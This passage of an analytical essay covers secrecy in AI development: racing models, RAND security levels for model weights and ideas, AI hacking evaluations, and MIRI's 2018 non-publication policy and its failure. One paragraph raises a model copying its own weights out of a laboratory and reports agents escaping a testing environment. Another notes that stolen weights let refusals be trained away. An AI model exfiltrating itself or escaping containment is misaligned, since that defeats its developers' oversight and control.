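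With the numbers in the first row, the project only has to keep its ideas secret for eight months, since anyone who starts copying them after that will be too late. It has to protect the code for the full twelve. This is much easier than keeping a secret forever, and it explains why Yudkowsky wanted people to know only what they needed to. If each person who knows the crucial ideas has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them each month, a group of 20 has about a 15% chance of a leak within eight months, and a group of 200 has about an 80% chance.

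Closure can also make a project lose a race it would have won by being open. Suppose a careful project needs 12 more months if it publishes everything from the start, but 15 if it works in secret. A rival would finish in month 13 by copying the published work, or in month 14 on its own. The project would then finish a month ahead of the rival if it publishes, and a month behind if it works in secret.

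The forecast has a weakness that was harder to see in 2017. Building a leading AI model takes more than labour, and a copier who saves 90% of the labour still has to pay for the computing power to train one. That slows copying for most thieves, though not for one who steals the finished weights.

### When rivals know who is ahead

The calculation assumes the rival is careless, but a team may cut corners because of what it knows about other teams. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models this mathematically.

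In the model, each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c − s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. Teams don't care who succeeds when *e* = 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. When *µ* is large, capability matters much more than reduced safety in determining who builds the first AI.

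The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful team is worth *s − s*(1 − *e*), or *es*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

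*es/µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

with safety capped at 1. Two teams that are complete enemies, with *µ* = 1, therefore each choose a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. If the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ, it can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Above that level, the runner-up would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking. Against a complete enemy (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk.

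The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, which surprised the researchers. Full information is usually the most dangerous, because teams become reckless whenever the two leaders are close together. If each team knows only its own capabilities, a reckless team can win only when all the teams are weak. But when skill matters little and the teams don't hate each other much, sharing information about capabilities is safer than having each team know only its own.

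This supports secrecy about progress, which is separate from secrecy about methods. A project can hide how its system works while telling everyone how far it has got, or publish its methods and keep quiet about its progress. The model covers only secrecy about progress and leaves out copying. If copying were added, a leak of methods would shrink Δ and so leave the leader less room for safety. No real laboratory can stay in the safest case for long, because it would have to be ignorant of its own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers in 2013 were close to that position, because nobody knew how hard AI was.

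The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that all teams dislike each other equally, and that only the first AI matters. Its designers suggested refinements, such as fuzzy information and enmity that varies between teams. In a later forum discussion, one reader argued that an AI might have to be fairly safe to work well, which would give even selfish teams a reason to be careful. Another wanted to add a government regulator. Both suggestions could change the result a lot. The assumption about speed fails at least sometimes, since Android found that code written in Rust, a safer language, also needed less review.

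### Which things to publish

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and one of the model's designers, examined what would happen if developers released their code and findings as soon as they could. The developers would then differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would approach the end of the race at about the same time.

Bostrom thought this could take away the leader's ability to pause. If the last part of a control system takes six months to build and test, and nobody can start on it until the rest of the AI works, a developer with a long lead can wait. In a close race, waiting may let a competitor take the lead, and if there are many competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without the controls. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Bostrom reached the same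 conclusion about leads as Yudkowsky, but without relying on Yudkowsky's forecast of a year in which any leak is fatal.

But Bostrom also saw real benefits in openness. It makes it less likely that one small group will control the most powerful technology in the world, which was a large part of OpenAI's original case. Developers who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to hurry. Outsiders may also notice dangers that insiders have talked themselves out of seeing. He called his conclusions tentative and preferred to judge each kind of openness separately:

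- Sharing safety techniques seemed to him plainly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else.
- Openness about a project's goals and governance was generally welcome, because it could build trust.
- Openness about capabilities had mixed effects. It helps governments and the public prepare, but he cited the race model as a reason for caution.
- Openness about science and code was mostly a problem near the end, since anything published many years earlier would have spread by then anyway.

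A project could therefore start open and close later. But Bostrom pointed out that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness doesn't commit it to sharing anything that matters. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and thought many people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI.

A simple formula in Bostrom's paper also implies that a small, careful project is at a disadvantage against larger ones if nobody shares anything, because each group then has to find every key idea itself. Say an AGI requires five ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any one of them in the time available. The researcher's chance of finding all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Ten people who pool their discoveries have a 65% chance of finding each idea and a 12% chance of finding all five, which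 makes them nearly 12,000 times as likely to succeed. If only one idea is missing and the rest are public, they are only 6.5 times as likely. A small project is therefore better off if its bigger rivals keep publishing while it doesn't, but they may not.

### Guarding weights and guarding ideas

The memo mostly discusses code, but by the 2020s the most valuable thing to steal was a model's weights. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and the developer also needed the data and the methods. Someone who steals the weights skips all of this and can run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a language model processes.

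RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers each level should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

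Yudkowsky's "adequate" operational security corresponds roughly to level 4, because he asked for protection against anything short of an unusual effort by a major government. His "excellent" grade is close to level 5.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. The examples were a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak needed a sophisticated break-in, because people with authorised access passed the models on, and encryption and guards are little use against such people. The world survived both leaks, but the models were far too weak to test Yudkowsky's forecast.

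Laboratories don't claim to be safe from every attacker. The security standard that Anthropic put into effect in May 2025 is aimed mainly at non-state attackers, with no guarantee against a state that specifically targets the company. In 2026 OpenAI said it had strengthened its security controls for a model that might have "critical" hacking abilities, but did not claim to meet a particular RAND level. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading laboratories falls short of level 5 and will probably still fall short when AI can automate much of AI research. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their laptops, though the speaker expected this to become rarer.

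The task force includes more than 50 people from laboratories, data centres and government. It wants American laboratories to be able to switch on level 5 protection within three to six months of deciding to. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write down the requirements. Preparing in advance is sensible because such protection is expensive and awkward to work under. But in the leak example above, the project lost its lead through a leak in month 3, so a laboratory that waited until the dangerous year began might still be installing its defences when its work was stolen.

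Ideas are harder to guard than weights. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a security team can restrict where they are stored and watch for large transfers. But a useful training trick may fit in one sentence. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), identified 44 ways such ideas could leak. The experts consulted for the report considered leaks through people highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability.

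The report's central remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know all of it. This is the same idea as Yudkowsky's closed group. The report sets out five security levels for ideas, as it does for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought laboratories could start on the first three immediately, with measures such as classifying documents and watching for disloyal insiders. The top two could require shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expected these measures to change how a laboratory works, and thought some might be impossible without government help. They also noted that an organisation might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas only at level 2. In the memo's terms, such a project would have nearly adequate opsec but poor closure.

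The same report offers a way to estimate what stolen ideas are worth. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a year's worth of ideas cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 2.8, and two years' worth cuts it by a factor of 8. Keeping two years of discoveries secret therefore helps a laboratory roughly as much as having eight times the computing power, and a rival with eight times the laboratory's computing power could match it without stealing anything.

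### What laboratories stopped sharing

When Bostrom wrote in 2016, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and often released code. The best young researchers wanted to publish because publishing built their reputations, so a laboratory that forbade it would have struggled to hire them.

This changed as the work became more valuable. In March 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, design and training data from its technical report on the model, citing both competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months, and that OpenAI was restricting which employees could discuss sensitive projects. Six months is short by the memo's standards, but in the leak example, delaying the idea from month 3 to month 9 would have moved the copier from month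 7 to month 13.

Commercial rivalry explains most of this secrecy about as well as fear of catastrophe does. The laboratories have acquired some closure without the agreement among staff that Yudkowsky wanted, and it protects careless companies just as well as careful ones. The laboratories still publish a good deal about safety. Google's account of how it accidentally trained a model not to mention its shortcuts is an example of the kind of openness Bostrom favoured.

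It is less clear whether any of them has a lead worth protecting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models, which anybody can download, lagged leading models by six to ten months in its 2025 tests of hacking ability, and by less in tests covering progress up to February 2026. It warned that open-weight models might not repeat the larger jumps that leading models had made since. These lags are well short of the two years that Yudkowsky considered adequate, though the real lead may be longer, because hacking is only one ability and laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released.

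### A break-in for $168

AI is also changing who can carry out an attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

AISI then built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company network whose designers had considered likely attacks and reviewed its defences, and it has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)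 adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a member of the public couldn't get the same help just by asking. No security team was watching for the intrusion or trying to stop it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. And the target was a simulated company, not an AI laboratory with a full-time security staff.

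*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gives a more mixed picture. In tests of finding new flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class, "Elite".

Even so, the result undermines the way both Yudkowsky and RAND graded security. Both ranked defences by the kind of attacker they could stop, assuming that skill is scarce and that the most skilled attackers mostly work for states. An amateur with an unguarded copy of GPT-6.2 Astra would have skill that these rankings assume amateurs lack. "Your little brother cannot steal the IP", an easy test to pass in 2017, is therefore becoming harder. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience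 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

When models can find security flaws, the first theft is more serious because the thief can use the stolen model to attack the next laboratory. With the weights, the thief can run the model without the company's monitoring and try to train away its refusals. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own flaws, and they have the models first, but that advantage lasts only until the weights are stolen.

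Finally, operational security now has to guard against the laboratory's own AI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warned that a sufficiently capable model might copy its own weights out of the company's computers before its training was complete. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the testing environment that was supposed to contain them, though no one has reported that they copied out their weights. Guards and staff screening can't help much against a model that the laboratory is training on its own machines.

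### Rediscovery, distrust and states

The oldest objection to closure, which Yudkowsky heard from people who wanted to publish, is that somebody else will have the same idea in six months. Closure can be worth having even if this is true. In the leak example, a rival who rediscovers the crucial idea in month 6 and needs four more months finishes in month 10 instead of month 7. The careful project gains three months, though it still finishes two months after the rival.

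Secrets protect a lead for longer if a rival needs several of them. A rival with a 50% chance of rediscovering each of five ideas in time would have only about a 3% chance of finding them all if the chances were independent. They probably aren't, because researchers at different laboratories read the same papers and use similar hardware. If one group has just thought of something, that is some evidence that it has become easier for everyone to think of. A project also can't easily tell which of its secrets others already know, because they may be keeping them secret too.

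Secrecy can also make rivals more hostile. Armstrong and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that it interferes with building trust and so makes agreements harder to reach. Their formulas show how much this could matter. For two teams with *µ* = 2 and an enmity of 0.5 who know everything about each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 23%. It falls to 19% if they hide their capabilities and nothing else changes, but rises to 33% if hiding them raises the enmity to 1. In this example, secrecy lowers the risk only if enmity stays below about 0.66. Nobody has measured enmity between real laboratories or how secrecy affects it, so we can't tell from the model whether secrecy would raise or lower their risk. Yudkowsky warned of a related danger, that a failed attempt to create one leading project could leave the world with a worse competitor than before.

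The hardest objection to answer is that a small group can't keep secrets from a state. A forum commenter who had worked with secrets for much of their career predicted that a small safety-minded group would slow itself down while better-resourced organisations learned nearly everything it knew. The commenter thought that interesting information always gets out eventually, and that secrecy mostly controls how fast. The leak calculation suggests that slowing the spread may be enough if the dangerous period lasts only a year. Keeping code from thousands of companies and hobbyists also has some value even if one or two governments have it, because each additional holder might be careless.

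This answer is weaker for a project that a state is determined to steal from, and by 2026 leading AI laboratories were obvious targets. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that a project may be unable to keep its weights from a determined state without government help, and considers what would happen if the American government took direct control of AGI development. A government project could have far better security. Hastings-Woodhouse would also give it a board with the power to stop training, formal checkpoints where staff must show that continuing is safe, and a plan for responding to stolen weights.

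In 2017, Yudkowsky considered a single global project and rated it "unrealistic". Ideally, such a project could spend ten or more extra years on alignment because it would have no competitors, but he told readers not to try to create one. He didn't expect any government able to run it to be trustworthy, and he doubted even military-grade security for the same reason. So the defences most likely to keep out a hostile state come from another state, which may then want a say in what the project builds.

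## Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

In 2018, MIRI had only ideas to protect. Soares, who signed that November's announcement and wrote it with other staff, called the new rule "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because MIRI expected the release to have a specific safety benefit.

MIRI would now need a reason to publish a result, whereas most research institutes need a reason to withhold one. Yudkowsky had recommended the same "default deny" principle for an AGI's capabilities, because if nobody makes a decision, the worst outcome is a delay.

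The rule covered "most" results, mainly those from some new lines of research. In a fundraising post four days after the announcement, MIRI (2018) described it as the policy for the directions it had been building up over the previous two years. Work on agent foundations continued alongside them, and MIRI had just explained it to the public in *Embedded Agency*, a series about reasoning systems that are part of the world they reason about. Even so, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), a larger share of its research went unpublished that year than Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, had expected.

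In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Soares had already said that some exploratory work would stay private until at least late 2017. He wanted to avoid bringing AGI closer and to free up his researchers' attention.

### Research meant to remove confusion

Soares's case for the rule depends on the kind of research MIRI was doing, which it called deconfusion. He defined this as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", and gave infinity as an example. At ten, he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondered what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused too. At twenty he could think about it clearly, despite being a lesser mathematician, because later mathematicians had worked out concepts that other people could learn.

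Soares thought AI researchers in 2018 were still roughly where those mathematicians had been. A program that plays Go reasons only about a Go board, which is one reason nobody fears that it will take over the world. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but he couldn't say exactly what distinguishes a Go program from a hunter-gatherer, who seems to reason about the real world even with muddled beliefs about forest spirits.

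A result of this kind may have no practical use. For example, MIRI's theory of logical induction shows how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Machine learning researchers didn't use it, and Soares didn't expect them to. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down a theory of how to do this.

MIRI disclosed only the outlines of the new research. Its staff were writing software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell. They were looking for an alternative to gradient descent that would be just as broadly applicable but transparent and alignable from the start, even if slower or harder to use. They also wanted to make parts of thinking transparent without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet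 studied on a computer. Soares admitted that the case for this research rested mainly on abstract arguments, with few concrete demonstrations.

Outsiders could only guess at the rest. Bensinger (2018) linked the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*. One reader then wondered what could replace neural networks, reasoning that any model that recognises cats will be complicated however people build it.

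### The five reasons

Soares gave five reasons for the policy, but said he was describing how he thought about it and wasn't trying to persuade every rational reader to think the same way.

His first reason was urgency. MIRI considered AGI a likely cause of existential catastrophe, and the speed of progress in machine learning alarmed many of its staff. But urgency supports secrecy only if secrecy speeds research up, and counts against it if it slows research down.

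Soares also saw little use in sharing half-formed ideas. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in three lines of mathematics. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI's work at the time was, at best, like Faraday's notes. He also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why it had done the research, so he doubted they were getting much out of it.

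This example partly weakens his argument. Maxwell said he found his equations by reading Faraday, which he couldn't have done if Faraday had kept everything private until it was ready. Publishing rough ideas can be useful even if nearly every reader ignores them, as long as one reader can build on them as Maxwell did. A LessWrong user called John_Maxwell offered MIRI some help of this kind. The user pointed out that MIRI used "optimisation" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences, and suggested that mixing the two meanings was causing unnecessary confusion.

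Soares's third reason was the time and attention that explaining takes. He expected MIRI to reach the critical insights sooner if its researchers didn't have to write for outsiders or defend their intuitions to a wide audience. Many startup founders say working in secret helps them focus, though Soares didn't consider focus a major reason by itself. Ben Pace, another LessWrong user, found this part convincing and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that working alone for three years in the 1940s gave him confidence in his own judgement. However, a mathematician who works alone for three years can still publish afterwards.

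Writing for others can also be part of the research. Soares himself said that writing the logical induction paper left the researchers less confused. MIRI (2019) said much the same about *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a public paper on how a trained system can end up with goals that differ from its training objective. A group could get some of this benefit from internal write-ups, but only if its members wrote for colleagues who didn't already understand the ideas.

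The fourth reason was that researchers feared that insights about alignment might help others build more capable AI, and this fear inhibited their thinking. Soares thought the fear "not unreasonable." Many MIRI researchers shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to think through, and he suspected that these included most of the deep ideas they were looking for. So MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everybody knew that nothing would get out without a long, irritating procedure and the active support of everyone involved. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there.

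These reports came from people who already worried about leaks, and Soares gave no figures and didn't compare what the open and closed sessions produced. But the problem he described has some independent support. A researcher with MIRI funding, whom the policy didn't directly affect, later explained that they published nearly everything because they dropped any line of inquiry that seemed likely to increase risk. That may be wise, but it means some ideas never get examined.

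Soares's last reason was that the new rule let researchers put off checking whether an idea was dangerous. They had been checking before they told their own colleagues. Now they could talk first and check only if somebody wanted to release the idea more widely. Soares said this helped even when the fear turned out to be silly. The checks could be slow. MIRI reportedly took almost six months to decide whether to release logical induction, which contained a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

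Only the fourth of these reasons is that publishing might do harm. Most of the others would apply almost as well to an institute that studied something completely safe. A lack of time, for example, is a reason not to write papers, but not a reason to hide existing notes. Donald Hobson, another commenter, suggested that MIRI put rough scraps online once it understood an area well enough to be confident that they were safe, since dedicated readers would work through them anyway. This would take little time, so the main remaining objections are that MIRI might misjudge the danger and that people talk less freely when their notes may become public.

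### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two analogies to explain how alignment research might or might not speed up AI. The harmless case was like interval arithmetic, which uses a lower and an upper bound in place of a single number. If you know that a quantity lies between 2.0 and 2.1, then its square root lies between 1.414 and 1.450. The bounds guarantee a limit on the error, but the calculation is no faster than ordinary arithmetic. Discovering it would have given people a new and safer way to calculate, with no risk of speeding up anyone's neural network. If the results of MIRI's research turned out like this, Soares thought MIRI should spread them as widely as possible, especially once they were easy to explain.

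MIRI worried that it might discover something about how to aim an optimiser that was as fundamental as probability theory, and that other people might use it to build stronger optimisers. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms, even though it can't sort pictures of cats on its own and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much.

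Soares argued that nobody could reliably tell the two cases apart in advance, because nobody knows which ideas a basic insight may lead to five or ten years later. The mathematicians who worked out the odds of dice games in the 1650s could hardly have foreseen that their work would be used in neural networks. He therefore wanted to treat many alignment insights as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", and accepted that this might mean very long delays. MIRI could publish a result later but couldn't take it back once it was out. Waiting also let MIRI choose its audience, which might be the general public or only another closed safety group.

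Some invented numbers show when waiting makes sense. Suppose a result has a 90% chance of being like interval arithmetic, in which case publishing it does 1 unit of good, and a 10% chance of being like probability theory, in which case publishing it does *h* units of harm. Publishing at once is worth

0.9 − 0.1*h*

on average. Suppose MIRI instead waits until it knows which kind of result it has, releases it only if it is harmless, and loses a third of the benefit through the delay. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6, so it is the better choice if *h* is greater than 3.

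This assumes that MIRI finds out in time. If finding out took as long as it did for probability theory, MIRI would have to either publish without knowing or never publish. Soares also conceded that releasing a result later leaves others less time to build on it, and that someone else may waste effort rediscovering it in the meantime.

Soares thought the worry about capabilities mattered less if AGI was close. If deep learning was about to produce AGI, a new theory would have little time to influence how developers built it, and most of the value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. In the example, if the chance of a dangerous result falls from 10% to 1%, waiting is better only when *h* is greater than 33. Many people at MIRI thought AGI might come soon, but opinions differed, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close.

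His reasons are therefore in tension, because haste matters most if AGI is close, while the danger of advancing AI capabilities matters most if it is far away. Someone unsure of the timing can reasonably worry about both, but the two reasons can't both apply fully.

### What Soares expected to lose

Soares conceded five costs, which he expected to be substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out working with them.
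- Researchers elsewhere would miss insights that could have sped up their own work.
- MIRI would get fewer ideas and less feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping research private would take effort and have social costs.

He planned to work hard on the first, partly through workshops and summer programmes, and wasn't very worried about the second. He thought MIRI would probably face the other three in full. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier for most of its research. By 2018 it was less short of money and no longer thought persuading other people was what it did best.

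Soares still forecast "a significant net speed-up to our research progress". He didn't say how large it would be, when it would appear, or how anyone could measure it. A year later he reported that progress in 2019 had been slower than expected, but this doesn't show whether MIRI would have done better if it had kept publishing by default.

### An exception for Evan Hubinger

MIRI applied the policy more flexibly than the announcement suggested. Evan Hubinger came to MIRI in 2019 after an internship at OpenAI, where he had worked with Paul Christiano. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, he announced that his research would remain public by default and that MIRI had agreed this was a reasonable exception. He worked on inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue the objective its developers trained it on, and wanted to keep collaborating with people at other institutions. He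 would still review his results for possible harm before releasing them.

A comment from MIRI below his post, probably by Soares, went further and said that if everyone involved in a research programme thought it should obviously be public, it should be made public without much bureaucracy. The commenter said the policy was there "to enable researchers, not to annoy them", but warned that publishing is so normal in machine learning that many people would call their work obviously safe when the evidence didn't justify it.

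This is hard to reconcile with the argument from probability theory. If nobody can tell which insights are dangerous, a team's agreement that its work is obviously safe is weak evidence that the work is safe. The comment makes more sense if MIRI's main concern was how freely its people could think. Researchers who talk more openly in private need a firm promise that what they say will stay private, so releasing any of it has to be difficult. Hubinger didn't want such a promise, and MIRI had little to gain by imposing one on him.

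In the same discussion, a member of the LessWrong team said they had advised a friend looking for alignment work not to accept secrets lightly. They wrote that people who accept one wrong secret find it too much effort to talk to outsiders, because they might let it out by accident, and gave MIRI as an example.

### First reactions

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, published within a week of the announcement, called MIRI the first organisation to stop openly publishing all of its findings. OpenAI's charter had said that it expected to publish less for reasons of safety and security, but OpenAI was still in the early stages of working out how. Jack Clark, its policy director, told Axios that MIRI's step was useful, if only because it would show other researchers what happens when an organisation does this. Those researchers could observe some consequences,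 such as changes in MIRI's hiring and the number of papers it published, much more easily than they could judge the quality of the work it withheld.

Pace wrote on LessWrong that the decision made sense for research but was a very bad strategy for outreach and building the alignment field. Soares had partly answered this in the announcement. He believed outreach and field-building already made up most of the world's research activity motivated by AGI safety, so MIRI could do more good by working directly on the core problems.

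Hobson replied that this overlooked people who hadn't joined the field yet. Somebody who might work at MIRI in five years would probably be reading its papers already, to find out whether they could do the work, and would arrive with years of practice thinking about the right problems. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related questions, expected to be frustrated if it duplicated insights MIRI already had, but still thought the policy might be beneficial. Soares had invited outside researchers in this position to get in touch or consider joining MIRI.

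Duplication does have one advantage, which John_Maxwell described using an example from NASA. The agency has had three teams write the same software independently and taken a majority vote of the programs' outputs, since all three are unlikely to contain the same bug. Separate alignment teams might also avoid sharing a fatal mistake, and teams that don't read each other's work are more independent. But somebody has to compare the results, and nobody outside MIRI could compare their work with results that MIRI didn't release.

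Davidmanheim found the argument about closed rooms familiar from biosecurity, where researchers avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain attacks because the discussion might give someone the idea. He agreed that separating what you think about from what you can say is a burden.

MIRI soon lost at least one donor over the policy. In December 2018, a longtime donor who reviewed the whole field each year decided that they couldn't donate again in good faith. They accepted that secrecy might be necessary, but pointed out that an organisation would look the same from outside if it had produced nothing, or if its staff just enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. They suggested that large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to small ones.

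A year later, one of MIRI's defenders replied that MIRI had been just as hesitant about logical induction, which turned out to be a real result. This fairly answers the suspicion that MIRI kept quiet only when it had nothing to show, but the donor still couldn't judge from it whether the work MIRI was now withholding was any good.

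## What happened at MIRI under the policy

Soares had forecast that not publishing by default would, on net, significantly speed up MIRI's research. Two years later, MIRI gave up on the main research programme the policy covered.

### Hiring, spending and published work

In 2017 MIRI set out to add ten research staff by the end of 2019, because the new research involved a lot of programming and would benefit from a larger team. By the end of 2018 it had added three, including the noted Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and expected to reach six to eight by the deadline. Money wasn't the obstacle to hiring. MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, about $6 million in 2019 and slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, when it paid to relocate staff during the pandemic. The total for the three years was about $17 million, though not all of it went on the private research.

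Soares had worried that secrecy would make recruiting harder. In 2018 more than 170 people applied for 30 places on a summer programme that MIRI helped to run, compared with 50 applicants for 20 places the year before. But they applied before the announcement, so the figures show only how much interest there was beforehand. Hiring was already slow. Of the people who attended MIRI's eight workshops for computer scientists that year, one joined full-time, four took internships and about ten had good prospects of joining within a year.

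The best public measure of MIRI's research in 2018 comes from Scott Garrabrant, who made a set of forecasts and later scored the published work against them. A score of 1 meant limited progress, 2 meant weak to modest, and 3 meant modest.

| Area | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How a reasoner can model a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| How an agent can safely delegate to a more capable one | 2 | 1 |
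| How to stop a system's parts from working against the whole | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

A low score could mean that the researchers discovered less than Garrabrant expected or that they published less of what they discovered. MIRI warned that the scores weren't a good guide to its overall progress because so much of the work was private. It then stopped making these forecasts because it couldn't predict what it would disclose in 2019. The policy had therefore removed one of the few ways to test Soares's forecast.

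Outsiders had only MIRI's own summaries of the private research. MIRI described its 2018 progress as steady and significant but much slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of writing software. It reported slower progress than expected in 2019 and limited progress in 2020.

MIRI still published some work. Its favourites in 2020 were Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" and "infra-Bayesianism", by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. Cartesian frames describe an agent mathematically without fixing in advance where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner is considering. MIRI said its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

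### The main project fails

In December 2020, MIRI (2020) announced that its senior staff had lost confidence in the research directions they had started in 2017. Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about, an attempt to find new foundations for AI that didn't rely on gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and some moved to different experiments. By the end of 2021, most of the engineers had gone.

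Soares wasn't sure why the project had failed. He suggested three possible causes: mistakes in how MIRI carried it out, the difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory. He didn't suggest that secrecy had played a part, though it could have contributed to any mistakes, for example by keeping away somebody who would have noticed them.

He did say that he and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. This is some evidence against his forecast that the policy would speed research up, but it doesn't refute it. The work might have gone even more slowly if MIRI had published it, and nobody can observe how fast the same people would have progressed on the same problem under a different publication rule.

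Some invented numbers show how little the failure tells us. Suppose that a project this ambitious has a 5% chance of success if it works in the open, and that secrecy, if it really helps, doubles this to 10%. Somebody who starts out thinking it equally likely that secrecy helps or makes no difference then learns that a secret project has failed. The chance that secrecy helps is now

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 49%

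so their view should hardly change. The failure would be much stronger evidence if MIRI had attempted something that usually works.

MIRI's experience shows that a group can have money, able researchers and the privacy to think, and still not succeed. It is much weaker evidence about whether the policy prevented any harm. If MIRI found no powerful new way to build AI, it probably had little of that kind to leak, but only people who have seen the private work can judge.

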